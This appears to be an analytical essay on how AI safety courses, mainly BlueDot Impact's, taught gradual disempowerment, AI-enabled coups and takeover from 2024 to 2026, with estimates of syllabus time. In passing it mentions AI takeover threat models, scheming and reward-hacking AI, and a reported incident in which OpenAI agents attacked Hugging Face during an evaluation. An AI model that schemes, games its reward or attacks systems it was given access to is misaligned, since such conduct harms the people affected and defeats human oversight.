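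### A five-day introduction

BlueDot Impact first ran its Intro to Transformative AI course from 2 to 6 December 2024. Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The course took about 15 hours, had 20 places and required no technical background. On the launch page, also titled *Intro to Transformative AI*, BlueDot discouraged anyone who wanted a broad overview of AI's effects on society from taking the course, because it was about risks from increasingly capable systems.

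BlueDot's staff were already thinking about those effects, though. On the third day of the course, Jones (2024) wrote in *Why we run our AI safety courses* that AI able to take over most jobs was a realistic possibility within ten years. He thought this would transform the world even if nothing else about society changed. He also imagined governments creating thousands of civil servants or military strategists in minutes, which is close to the starting point of the coups report.

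By November 2025, the course's unit on risks, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, had four core readings: Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Jones's *What risks does AI pose?*, *Deadly by Default* and *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Newcomers were therefore assigned both Christiano's stories and Jones's later version of them. BlueDot had made Christiano's post optional in its alignment course in 2024, and may have made it a core reading here at this course's launch or at any time in the following year.

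The same unit had seven optional readings, including *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Neither text existed when the first 20 people took the course, so BlueDot must have added them in 2025. The core readings still covered the older argument about measurable goals and competition, but not the newer one about people losing their bargaining power.

### An economics course that came and went

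BlueDot Impact also advertised a course for economists, with a round in February 2025. Its *Economics of Transformative AI* describes five weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, and mentions a five-day version. Participants would study how AI could change markets, labour and growth.

This overlaps with gradual disempowerment, which starts from the loss of wages. But a course can cover wages thoroughly and still leave out the question of who will hold power once most people no longer earn them. BlueDot also wanted participants with a background in economics, so the course wasn't meant for newcomers in general.

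The course list that BlueDot Impact published in July 2026 included neither the economics course nor Intro to Transformative AI. AGI Strategy had become the recommended starting point, with a two-hour self-paced course, The Future of AI, for people who wanted something shorter.

### Why BlueDot redesigned its courses

In 2025, BlueDot Impact attributed the redesign to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December 2024. The model's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot concluded that progress wouldn't slow down and that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for the progress it expected. It then interviewed more than 50 experts and read published work on AI safety strategy.

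BlueDot asked the experts how soon AI might pose major risks and how many resources it would take to control. It also asked how quickly dangerous capabilities would spread, whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. None of these questions was about ordinary people losing influence, but power concentration came up because it affected which strategies the experts preferred. Those most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power leaned towards decentralised development and a more resilient society.

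That disagreement is a good reason to teach power concentration early. Students who have studied only terrorism and cyberattacks may see central control as the obvious answer. The coups report gives them a reason to ask who would oversee the people in control.

BlueDot organised its new courses around defence in depth, the practice of relying on several independent safeguards in case one fails. A nuclear reactor has control rods, backup cooling and a containment vessel, for example. BlueDot's plan had five layers:

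- prevent the training of dangerous AI models
- detect dangerous capabilities and actions
- constrain what dangerous systems can do
- help society withstand the harm they cause
- adapt to a world with AGI

The last layer, adaptation, is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment. In that scenario, AI systems may do exactly what their owners want, so there may be no dangerous model to stop and no attack to withstand. BlueDot's examples of adaptation were economic reform, new forms of government and "redefining human purpose", and it wanted economists, governance researchers and philosophers to work on them. Such work could include gradual disempowerment, although the announcement didn't mention it by name.

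Competition causes a different problem for this plan, because it can weaken several layers at once. In an invented example, if each of the five layers misses one threat in five and they fail independently, one threat in 3,125 gets through all of them. If a race makes everybody cut corners until each layer misses half, one in 32 gets through, nearly a hundred times as many. The comparison with reactors works only if no single pressure can damage every safeguard.

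BlueDot's stated reasons explain why it wanted broader courses, but they explain less about why it chose these readings. Timing probably explains much of the choice, because the most developed texts on how society might adapt to AGI came out in the same year that BlueDot was looking for material on the subject.

### Luke Drago's part

Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, had been BlueDot's governance specialist. In the redesign announcement, BlueDot named him and Jones as examples of what people had achieved in the specialist role, and listed the series among Drago's achievements. The announcement was partly a job advertisement, so BlueDot had reason to mention successful former staff. It didn't credit Drago with the new course design.

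Drago may have left before the new courses took shape. The event page *Planning a career in the age of A(G)I* has a biography, apparently his, of a speaker who had left his recent role to work full-time on keeping people relevant after AGI. The page also says that another speaker, Josh Landes, had run the latest edition of BlueDot's governance course.

Drago may have persuaded colleagues while he worked at BlueDot, or they may have read the series because they knew him, but there is no good evidence that he caused the change. BlueDot also chose texts by Hammond, by Kulveit and colleagues, and by Forethought. In AGI Strategy, it assigned the coups report to everyone and *The Intelligence Curse* only to participants who chose gradual disempowerment. If Drago's connection had been the main reason for teaching these topics, BlueDot would probably have given his own text the more prominent place.

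### What BlueDot was teaching by late 2025

BlueDot planned to launch the new courses from late 2025. On 17 October it published *Gradual disempowerment summary* (Chakravorty and Erwan, 2025), its own short version of the gradual disempowerment argument. By November its podcast of course readings included the first part of Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*. The podcast also carried *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine. These three texts later became the core readings on gradual disempowerment in AGI Strategy.

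In *Technical AI Safety*, a participant in BlueDot's 2025 technical course describes studying gradual disempowerment in the unit on minimising harm and writing a "kill chain" for it. A kill chain breaks an attack into steps so that defenders can look for one they could block. The method is a slightly odd fit for a process with no attacker, but it requires people to set out what would happen first and what would have to follow.

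The earliest dated reading list for AGI Strategy is from March 2026. BlueDot had written and recorded much of the material by autumn 2025, so it probably taught gradual disempowerment in the first rounds of the course too, though it may have arranged the readings differently.

### AGI Strategy in spring 2026

BlueDot Impact says most people start with its AGI Strategy course. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, the organisation says it rejects more than half of applicants and looks for people who are already taking action. It also says the course doesn't cover algorithmic bias, fairness or the full range of social effects of current AI. Kasirzadeh argues that present-day harms of this kind could build up into a catastrophe. BlueDot had added material on social change after AGI, but it left out much of the research on the social harm that AI could cause before then.

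The threats came in the third of five units. In early March 2026, BlueDot Impact assigned everyone the same five readings to begin with:

- *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*
- *Reframing AGI Threat Models*
- *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*
- an article on AI and bioterrorism
- Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups

Every participant had one text about AI seizing power and another about people using AI to seize it. None of the five titles was specifically about gradual disempowerment. The optional readings were *The Adolescence of Technology* and an article on AI-powered cyberattacks.

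After a lesson on prioritising threats, the course split into four options: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and critical infrastructure collapse. The outline on BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* page of 12 March lists these options, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* still listed them on 2 April. Participants presumably chose among them, so someone most interested in pandemics could finish the course without reading much about gradual disempowerment, although they would still have been assigned the coups report.

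In April, BlueDot Impact listed only two items for the power concentration option, the video summary of AI 2027 and the coups report. If BlueDot hadn't changed the shared readings since March, participants had already been assigned the report, so only the video was new.

The option on gradual disempowerment had more new material. In May, BlueDot Impact listed *The Intelligence Curse*, the first part of *AI and Leviathan*, and its own summary of the gradual disempowerment paper as core readings. The full paper was optional, as were *What failure looks like* and a text on AGI, government and free society, presumably the one by Bullock, Hammond and Krier. Two other optional readings had titles about capitalism no longer needing workers and an AI takeover nobody would see coming.

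BlueDot had made a similar change before, when it replaced Christiano's post with Jones's account of it. A summary is easier for a newcomer to finish, and participants who chose this option also read longer readings by Drago and Laine and by Hammond. But people who read only the summary of Kulveit and colleagues may miss the uncertainties stated in the full paper, including its statement that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process.

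At least one participant went well beyond BlueDot's reading list on gradual disempowerment. In May 2026, soon after finishing the course, Collins published a reading list on the subject that includes decades of research on automation. Bainbridge, for example, argued in 1983 that operators who handle only the exceptional cases get too little practice to handle them well. In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, people who had an imperfect decision aid did worse than people who had none. This research gives some support to the claim that human oversight weakens when machines do most of the work, and none of it was on BlueDot's list for the option.

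By March 2026 the unit on defences was also narrower than in the 2025 plan. It had three layers: prevent dangerous training, constrain dangerous capabilities and withstand dangerous actions. BlueDot may have merged detection into one of these, but adaptation had no layer of its own. Participants who chose to study gradual disempowerment in one unit would find no matching layer of defence in the next. An introductory lesson on what success might look like could have filled part of the gap.

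BlueDot also had no separate course on adaptation by July 2026. It listed courses on strategy, governance, technical safety and biosecurity, but none on economics or how society might change. In 2025 it had said it was building courses for every layer, so this part of the plan was either late or abandoned.

### The governance course

BlueDot's earlier governance course was mainly about policy. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]*, a listing still online in July 2025, described a course on extreme risks, standards and regulation to reduce them, and foreign policy. By March 2026 BlueDot had a course called Frontier AI Governance, with a unit on "Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit".

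The readings matched the title only a little later. On 10 March, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* had a lesson called "Reframing the debate", with *Which Future?* and *Distributed vs centralized agents* as core readings. The 11 March outline for its *Frontier AI Governance* listed no other lesson in the unit.

By April, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* also had a lesson on the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development. Its core readings were *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, the coups report and *Extreme Power Concentration*. BlueDot therefore seems to have made power concentration a large part of this unit only that spring, a year after the coups report came out.

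This treatment was more demanding than the one in AGI Strategy. Participants read both the 80,000 Hours article and Forethought's report, so they could compare a coup with the slower routes to power that Hadshar describes. BlueDot recommended taking AGI Strategy first, so many participants had presumably already seen the coups report.

Between March and July, BlueDot Impact moved *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) from optional to core reading in *Unit 4*, and *Which Future?* from core to optional. It also added Christiano's *What failure looks like* as an optional reading.

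In August, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* page still listed both lessons, followed by an exercise on governing while AI progress accelerates. The next unit had a lesson, marked as work in progress, on how much direct control governments should have over AGI. This is one of the main disputes between people who fear misuse and people who fear concentrated power.

### The technical course

BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course gave these topics more space than its name suggests. In January 2026, Unit 1 had six core readings on why building AI safely is hard. Most were about problems with individual systems, such as alignment and reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the developers wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also on the list, covers what can go wrong when many AI systems interact.

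A text on multi-agent risk gives technical students a reason to look beyond one model at a time, even if it isn't about gradual disempowerment. For example, two trading systems might each pass every safety test and still cause a crash together. *What failure looks like* was optional in this unit, alongside two texts on why AI might try to defeat humanity and how it could.

The new topics came later in the course. In March, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* listed four core readings under "Building defences": the coups report, the summary of gradual disempowerment, and articles on AI-enabled pandemics and infrastructure collapse. These match the four options in AGI Strategy, except that all four were on one core list. By May the next lesson was called "Break the kill chain", according to the outline on BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* page. The 2025 participant seems to have written about one threat in depth,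 so participants may have read about all four threats and analysed one.

The table shows where BlueDot put the main texts in these courses' units on risks and defences. The dates are those of the lists, so BlueDot may have made the changes earlier.

| Course | *What failure looks like* | Gradual disempowerment paper or summary | *The Intelligence Curse* | Coups report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intro to Transformative AI, November 2025 | Core | Paper optional | Optional | Not listed |
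| Technical AI Safety, January to March 2026 | Optional | Summary core | Not listed | Core |
| AGI Strategy, March to May 2026 | Optional in one of four options | Summary core in one of four options | Core in one of four options | Core for everyone |
| Frontier AI Governance, April to July 2026 | Optional | Not listed | Not listed | Core |

The coups report had become the most widely assigned of the new texts. It may have helped that the report describes recognisable actors, such as presidents and chief executives, and proposes safeguards that engineers and officials could work on. Gradual disempowerment has less obvious remedies, so it is harder to fit into a course meant to end with a personal plan of action. But BlueDot hasn't given this as its reason.

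### AGI Strategy after the summer of 2026

BlueDot reorganised its AGI Strategy course again within a few months. According to BlueDot Impact, the third unit on 27 September 2026 had lessons on "Loss of Control", "Authoritarianism" and "Biological Misuse", followed by a final lesson that brought the arguments together. The outline no longer included the four options.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The new version's first unit includes a lesson on responding to the incident, so the version dates from after July. The attack would be an obvious reason to give loss of control its own lesson, but BlueDot may have planned the change before the attack.

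Gradual disempowerment no longer had its own lesson. It could still be part of "Loss of Control", since Jones had used the phrase "gradual loss of control" for a similar process in 2024. BlueDot could also have moved it to the opening lesson on what is at stake, or to a lesson in the fourth unit called "Following the transition". The lesson titles alone don't show whether BlueDot kept the topic. The change is mostly in presentation if the same readings remain under a broader heading, but if BlueDot dropped them, a participant could now finish the course without learning how aligned AI might leave people powerless.

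Power concentration probably remained under the heading of authoritarianism, which Jones had also used in 2024. The word clearly fits a president with an obedient robot army, but it fits Hadshar's fictional company Apex less well, because Apex never overthrows a government and its country keeps holding elections. A lesson on authoritarianism might therefore teach coups and leave out the economic route to concentrated power.

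The new arrangement may have brought the topic to more participants. The outline no longer presents the pathways as options, and it ends with a lesson that combines them, so participants probably now study all three. If so, someone who would once have chosen pandemics over power concentration would now study authoritarianism too.

The course made competition more explicit in its first unit, which had earlier included a lesson on steering the race to AGI and by September had one called "Competition and coordination problems". Participants therefore learned about competition as a cause before they studied any particular catastrophe, which suits an argument that applies to several catastrophes. The outline on BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* page also lists a lesson on "Pacing and alternative strategies" in the fourth unit.

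### MIT's week on threat models

MIT's AI Safety Fundamentals course covered the new topics in a single week in spring 2026. MAIA lists that week's topics as instrumental convergence, power-seeking, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and gradual disempowerment. Most of the other weeks were about alignment methods, evaluations and governance.

MIT's page for the week introduces gradual disempowerment and power concentration as structural risks, but neither is the main subject of a core reading. Two of the five core readings explain the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The others are a short statement on AI risk, Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic risks, and the video about AI 2027. Participants could learn about AI races and enfeeblement from the overview. If the video covered the scenario's "slowdown" ending, they would also see a small committee in charge of superintelligence.

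*Gradual Disempowerment* is one of seven recommended readings. The twelve further readings include the coups report, Kasirzadeh's paper and several texts on surveillance and democracy. MAIA assigns no work between meetings, so only people who read in their own time would get to any of these.

MIT's course gave gradual disempowerment more prominence than power concentration, while BlueDot's did the reverse. MIT listed the gradual disempowerment paper above the coups report and mentioned gradual disempowerment, but not power concentration, in its summary of the week. BlueDot assigned the coups report to everyone and made gradual disempowerment optional. MIT's order could reflect the interests of MAIA's organisers or which text they knew better, but it suggests that they weren't copying BlueDot's current list.

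### Harvard's CS 2881R

Barak's graduate course at Harvard was mostly about technical safety. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (July 2025), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he listed 19 questions the course might consider. They included how to define scheming, how to evaluate AI systems and how to defend against malicious instructions hidden in the text an AI reads. One question was about mass surveillance and individual freedom, and another was about warfare and international stability. None was specifically about people losing economic influence. Barak warned that the class would probably not get to many of the questions.

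In the same post, Barak asked o3 to summarise forecasters' predictions, and it produced nine scenarios. In one, an AI seeks power for itself. Others involve a tiny elite capturing most of the wealth, mass unemployment, and governments that watch and control everybody. These show applicants that an AI takeover is only one way for things to go badly. The figures attached to the scenarios are illustrations by an AI model, so they aren't evidence about what will happen.

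The course's list of dangers included the new topics from the first week. Jay, Natalia and Atticus, three students who wrote up that week, recorded a list ordered roughly from classic problems to ones that sound like science fiction. It starts with hacking and misuse. Gradual disempowerment comes later, alongside job losses and emotional attachment to AI, as a problem caused by widespread use. Concentration of power is next, grouped with surveillance and arms races, followed by stolen models and scheming AI, which hides its plans. The order doesn't show how likely each danger is, but it makes gradual disempowerment and power concentration look less exotic than scheming AI.

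The week's readings included a strong argument against some of these risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, and will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect regulation and economic incentives to keep people in charge. The class thought AI would probably advise people in medicine and defence rather than make the decisions. But students noted that savings in time and money could push organisations to hand more important work to AI, which is the first step in the argument about competition.

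The students compared this with AI 2027. Somebody objected that new technology spreads too slowly for the scenario's timeline to be realistic. Atticus replied that the danger in AI 2027 comes from competition and from AI used within a few fields, perhaps only inside AI companies, so the public doesn't have to adopt each new system. This is a good reply for AI takeover and for coups that rely on exclusive access. Slow adoption is a much bigger problem for the gradual disempowerment argument, in which people lose their influence only after AI has replaced them across the economy and the state.

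The students' practical work, however, was on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Applicants had to reproduce research on it to apply for the course, and a student presented follow-up experiments in the first class. Such experiments are much easier to run in a week than one on whether governments still listen to unemployed voters, which may be part of the reason technical courses leave structural risks to readings and discussion.

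Barak later gave concentrated power a more prominent place in his writing. His July 2026 Windows on Theory post, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, groups very bad outcomes into families that can overlap, including catastrophic misuse, misalignment with loss of control, and concentration of power among a few humans. The essay doesn't show what he will teach in another round of the course.

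### Courses that left the topics out

Some groups kept teaching the older topics. *AI, AGI, AI Safety* is the plan for the first meeting of an eight-week student programme run by Lawrence and Ida. The programme has weeks on alignment, training from human feedback, scalable oversight, robustness and unlearning, interpretability, technical governance and AI control, but none on structural risk, power concentration or gradual disempowerment.

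The organisers say they roughly based the programme on AI Safety Fundamentals. It probably dates from after June 2024, because it has weeks on robustness, unlearning and control, which BlueDot added to its alignment course that month. The plan may be older than the 2025 texts, so its organisers may not have been able to assign them. Either way, a campus group that borrowed BlueDot's technical course would also have borrowed its narrow treatment of these risks.

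The first meeting covered competition briefly, and only if time allowed. The plan gives half an hour to Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*, which is about the goals of very capable systems. If there was time left, participants would read the section on the AI race in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview and summarise one risk. They could then discuss whether one developer or many should lead, and whether governments should take over AI projects. These questions bear directly on who ends up with power.

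The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, had already covered competition in its 2023 overview. In March 2025, the contents list for AISES, the Center's course and textbook on AI safety, ethics and society, still had a section on the AI race and kept the other categories from 2023. The first chapter ended with a discussion of how these risks are connected. That chapter had no section on gradual disempowerment, but the 2023 overview had covered enfeeblement, the Center's closest earlier idea, as part of the AI race.

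## How much syllabus time did these topics receive?

In spring 2026, AGI Strategy allotted between about ten minutes and an hour and a half to power concentration and gradual disempowerment, depending on the option participants chose. BlueDot's alignment course of late 2024 allotted a few minutes to these topics for everyone. These figures are sums of the times organisers list for readings, exercises and discussions, so they reflect how long organisers expected participants to spend, not how long they actually spent.

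### A rule for counting

Core material, optional readings and live discussion need separate time totals, because optional readings may go mostly unread and a group can spend its discussion on whatever interests its members.

In these counts, "structural topics" means gradual disempowerment, power concentration, and competition that erodes oversight. The label is loose, but it covers the main risk scenarios other than AI takeover.

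Some readings mix topics. Christiano's *What failure looks like*, for instance, covers both a slow loss of control and a takeover. If a text or activity has clearly separate parts, only the relevant parts count towards a topic. Otherwise, the topic's low figure excludes it and the high figure includes all of it. The same minutes can therefore appear in the high figures for both structural topics and takeover.

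BlueDot usually lists one total time for several readings. The counts are based on an equal split of that time, so they are rough. For example, Forethought's coups report is on four BlueDot lists from 2026, and its share is 11 minutes on one, 12 or 13 on another, 25 on a third and 35 on the fourth. The larger shares are probably due to longer items on the same lists.

### AGI Strategy, option by option

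In April 2026, BlueDot Impact listed 55 minutes for mapping threats and 35 for prioritising them. The four options were power concentration (50 minutes), gradual disempowerment (85), pandemics (45) and infrastructure collapse (85). The two structural options, power concentration and gradual disempowerment, accounted for 135 of the 355 minutes, or 38%.

But 38% applies only to someone who completed all four options, which few participants can have been expected to do. BlueDot Impact tells applicants to spend three hours preparing for each meeting, and the full list would take nearly six. The threat unit is about as long as the others only if participants choose one option, in which case it takes 135 to 175 minutes. The other four units take 130, 175, 135 and 165 minutes without their optional parts, based on the times BlueDot Impact listed in March for the first unit. Any two options would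 bring the threat unit to more than three hours, although power concentration and pandemics together would exceed that by only five minutes.

BlueDot Impact also assigned everyone the coups report, one of five readings for mapping threats, which adds about 11 minutes. Someone who chose gradual disempowerment would therefore have spent about 96 minutes on structural topics. That total includes the 11 minutes for the coups report, the 70 that BlueDot Impact allotted to the option's three core readings, and the remaining 15 for the option's exercises.

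Someone who chose power concentration would have spent only about 50 minutes on these topics, because BlueDot Impact listed the coups report again in that option. Some of that time went to the AI 2027 video, which is partly about takeover. Those who chose pandemics or infrastructure would have spent only the 11 minutes on the coups report.

The longest option took up about 9% of the course's 15 hours of preparation, or nearly 11% counting the coups report. If participants had divided evenly among the four options, they would have spent an average of 42 minutes, or less than 5% of their preparation time. The real average could be quite different, since participants may have strongly preferred one option.

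AI takeover didn't get much time in this unit either. It was the main subject of one shared reading, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, and of none of the four options, so coups and takeover got roughly equal time in the part that everybody studied. But the next unit spent 30 minutes on preventing dangerous training and 50 minutes on constraining dangerous capabilities, both of which are partly defences against misaligned AI.

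Structural topics also came up outside the threat unit. The first unit had a 45-minute lesson on steering the race to AGI, for which BlueDot Impact assigned three readings, including *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically* and *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. The fourth unit had a half-hour lesson on withstanding dangerous AI actions, and one participant's notes on it are largely about how to avoid centralising power. If these lessons and the two mixed readings in the threat unit all count, someone who chose gradual disempowerment could have spent more than three hours on structural topics, or about a fifth of the preparation time. The last unit also set aside an hour to go deeper into one area, which could have been a structural topic.

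The live calls, which make up ten of the course's 25 hours, add more uncertainty. Participants in the two-hour call on threats could have spent almost all of it on gradual disempowerment or barely mentioned the topic.

BlueDot Impact's September outline doesn't list times for the lessons that replaced the options. If loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse shared three hours equally, authoritarianism would get an hour at most. That would be less time than the old option on gradual disempowerment took, but far more than the 11 minutes that many participants used to get on coups.

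### How the other courses compare

The table applies the same rule to each course. The rows cover different kinds of time, so shares are easier to compare than minutes.

| Course and part | Time counted | Structural topics | Misalignment and takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment course, live sessions, March 2024 | 770 min | 6–36 min | 98–268 min |
| Alignment course, core readings in unit 2, late 2024 | 130 min | 3–21 min | 58–114 min |
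| Intro to Transformative AI, core readings on risks, November 2025 | 80 min | 3–23 min | 43–63 min |
| AGI Strategy, threat unit with one option, spring 2026 | 135–175 min | 11–118 min | 11–72 min |
| Technical AI Safety, "Building defences", March 2026 | 50 min | 25 min | 0 min |
| Frontier AI Governance, first two lessons of unit 4, 2026 | 220 min | 70–220 min | 0–150 min |
| MIT, core readings in week 4, spring 2026 | 5 readings | 0–2 readings | 2–5 readings |

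The result is fairly clear in the first three rows, because the ranges don't overlap. Even if every mixed reading counts as structural, misalignment and takeover got nearly three times as much reading time as structural topics in the 2024 alignment unit, and nearly twice as much in Intro to Transformative AI. In AGI Strategy, the balance depends mostly on which option a participant chose.

#### The alignment course

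BlueDot Impact planned seven 110-minute learning sessions for March 2024. A half-hour activity on automation and complex failures took up 27% of the first session, but only 4% of all seven. Only the high figure includes this half-hour, because the activity left out competition. The other six minutes come from a 35-minute activity in which participants voted on six claims. One claim was about handing over control, so one-sixth of that activity is counted.

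Three of the other claims were about misalignment or takeover, and they account for about 18 minutes. Participants also spent 40 minutes explaining cases of misalignment to one another, and another 40 on the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI on people's judgements of its answers. The high figure also includes 170 minutes on alignment methods. These numbers reflect the course's scope more than any neglect of other topics, since a course on alignment should spend time on alignment.

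The unit's seven core readings took 130 minutes in BlueDot Impact's archived version, an average of about 19 minutes each. One was Jones's *What risks does AI pose?*, which has fourteen headings, including gradual loss of control and authoritarianism. If the text took the average time and its sections were equally long, those two sections would take about three minutes to read, though a word count would give a more accurate estimate. BlueDot's 2024 governance course also assigned the text, so its participants would have spent the same few minutes on those two sections.

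The high figure for structural topics also includes Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, in which companies compete for market share despite warnings about safety. BlueDot probably chose it mainly to explain misalignment, but readers could also learn about racing from it.

#### Intro to Transformative AI

BlueDot Impact allotted 80 minutes to four core readings on risk. If that time is split equally, Christiano's post gets 20 minutes, the same as in the 2022 alignment curriculum. Jones's text adds about three minutes on structural topics.

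The texts on gradual disempowerment were optional. Even the high figure of 23 minutes is less than 3% of a 15-hour course, though a group might have discussed the subject at length.

#### BlueDot's specialist courses

In Technical AI Safety, the coups report and the summary of gradual disempowerment took up about 25 of the 50 minutes that BlueDot Impact listed for the lesson "Building defences". The other two readings were about pandemics and infrastructure, so takeover is counted as zero minutes. That zero applies only to this lesson, since most of the course was about making individual AI systems safe. Participants may also have spent time on one of the structural topics in the exercise that followed.

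The governance course spent the most time on power concentration. BlueDot Impact lists lessons of 140 and 80 minutes and an hour-long exercise for the course's fourth unit. Two of the four readings assigned for the longer lesson, the coups report and *Extreme Power Concentration*, are directly about the topic. Dividing that lesson's time equally among the four readings gives these two 70 minutes, though if the coups report takes only about 15 minutes, the other would have to take 55 to reach that total. The high estimate of 220 minutes counts both lessons in full, because the whole unit is about racing and power. The exercise, on governing while AI progress accelerates, could add another hour.

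#### MIT

MIT listed no reading times for its week on threat models, so the only fair way to compare topics is by number of readings. The two core readings on AI's goals count towards takeover. Both high figures include the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues and the AI 2027 video, and the one for takeover also includes the short statement on AI risk.

Of the 24 core, recommended and further readings, ten were mainly about misaligned AI and six were mainly about disempowerment, coups, surveillance or threats to democracy. Five of those six were further readings, which participants were least likely to reach.

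### Listed minutes and real minutes

BlueDot's archived pages may not match what participants read in a particular round, but the reading list for the alignment unit has some independent confirmation. In a post on week 2 of *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a machine-learning researcher who took the course describes what appear to be all seven core readings in the archive.

The same blogger reports in a post on week 1 of *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024) that the reading took "a lot longer" than BlueDot's estimate of two to three hours a week, partly because looking up background took time. The optional readings took significantly more time still.

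Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 3% of responses to the end-of-course survey complained about the intensity of the course or the accuracy of its reading times. After the next round, Jones (2024) wrote in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that BlueDot often underestimated how long technical material would take. Structural topics need little mathematics or programming, so their time estimates may have been more accurate. If so, these topics took up a smaller share of participants' time than the listed minutes suggest.

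The table also covers only six courses, five of them BlueDot's, while dozens of student groups choose their own readings. It is useful for comparing BlueDot's courses with one another, but not for estimating an average for the field.

### Hardly anyone read a given optional text

In his review of the March 2024 round, Jones found that optional readings rarely had more than 20 readers each. He concluded that BlueDot should put most of its effort into the core material. He cautioned that those readers might be the most engaged participants, and that others might have read a text without marking it as finished.

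This figure excludes readings that had previously been core or that an exercise mentioned directly. Christiano's post had been core in the 2022 alignment course, so the figure probably doesn't cover it, and it may have had more readers. Jones also didn't give the number of participants, so we can't convert the 20 to a percentage.

Participants did read some of the optional material. Of their 8,400 ratings, 6,118 were for core readings, so presumably more than a quarter were for optional ones. But the archived alignment unit alone had 20 optional readings, so any one of them would reach only a few of the people who wanted to read more.

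If people behaved similarly in later courses, few would have read *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of seven optional readings in Intro to Transformative AI, or the coups report, one of twelve further readings at MIT. Making a text core reading therefore probably matters much more than adding it to a long list. Basing an exercise on an optional reading might work nearly as well, which would explain why Jones left such readings out of his figure.

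### Attendance and ratings

According to Jones, 74% of participants in the March 2024 round attended the last learning session, compared with an estimated 44% in the previous alignment course. His later review gives 71% for March and 67% for the round that began in June. He thought the drop might have happened because BlueDot had made the course a week longer. The main teaching on threats came in the first two sessions, when attendance was probably higher.

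People who attended a session may not have debated oversight much. Jones found that people in the early test groups agreed too much during voting activities, so BlueDot tried other statements to start livelier discussions. Some groups may therefore have spent their six minutes on something other than the claim about handing over control.

Participants rated the core readings highly in March, at an average of 4.35 out of 5. In June, every session's readings averaged above 4 except those in session 2, where BlueDot taught the main arguments about AI risk. Jones thought that session had unclear learning objectives and didn't meet them very well. The session's rating covers readings on misalignment as well as Jones's own text on risks, so it doesn't show that participants disliked the structural topics in particular.

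Jones also reported that most participants could recall the gist of the main technical methods in interviews. But participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. If people were unsure about catastrophic risk as a whole after several readings and discussions, three minutes on its structural forms probably didn't teach them much.

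Both reviews cover courses that ended before the gradual disempowerment paper and the coups report came out. They provide some evidence of how people use a syllabus, but none of whether the newer readings help participants understand the arguments. Testing this would require asking participants to explain the arguments before and after the course, and ideally again some months later.

### What participants wrote about

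The three public accounts below come from people keen enough to write about a course, so they are hardly typical of the thousands who took one. But they show that participants can learn about structural topics from material outside the lesson on threats, and don't always remember the point a reading was meant to make.

The machine-learning researcher and blogger who took the 2024 alignment course had expected AI to eliminate some jobs at first, after which people would retrain. Jones's *Why are people building AI systems?*, a week 1 reading, shocked the researcher. It estimates that companies selling AI workers could earn the equivalent of about 46% of US wages, based on how many jobs people can do remotely. The researcher concluded that economic power would become concentrated in a few companies, and wanted regulation that still let smaller competitors survive.

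That reading isn't in the table because it was part of the introductory week. A count of only the lessons on threats would therefore miss what may have been this participant's most memorable lesson on concentrated power.

In the week 2 post, the blogger summarised Jones's long list of risks in a few lines and didn't mention gradual loss of control separately. Karnofsky's picture of companies chasing market share while others warned about the risks seemed realistic to the blogger, though the opening seemed too dramatic. Ajeya Cotra's account of scheming AI seemed "anthropomorphised and unrealistic" by comparison. This participant found a convincing argument about competition in a reading on takeover, which is a good reason to give mixed readings a range of syllabus time for each topic rather than assign them to one.

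The mid-2026 post *a playbook for securing ai* describes BlueDot's "AI Safety Governance course", which its author had taken, but the readings and three layers of defence match AGI Strategy. The post discusses centralisation at length, warning that a single company or government could use AI to lock in permanent control, and that spreading AI widely would help terrorists and other small groups. The author favours Vitalik Buterin's proposal to develop defensive technologies that don't give more power to central authorities. But the argument the author marked with an asterisk was Karnofsky's, that AI systems no smarter than humans could defeat humanity if they worked together. The post doesn't mention gradual disempowerment, which would make sense if the author chose another option.

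One of the shared readings seems to have partly persuaded this participant. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) asks whether people should stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. In their post, the participant praises this division as "elegant and important" and uses it to sort a list of dangers, with concentration of power under misuse, but then calls it somewhat artificial.

Collins traces his interest in gradual disempowerment to the weekly discussions in AGI Strategy. He thought his background might give him more insight into this risk than into other AI risks. The listed minutes describe the weekly discussions less well than any other part of the course.

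## Were they taught as complements to takeover or as rivals?

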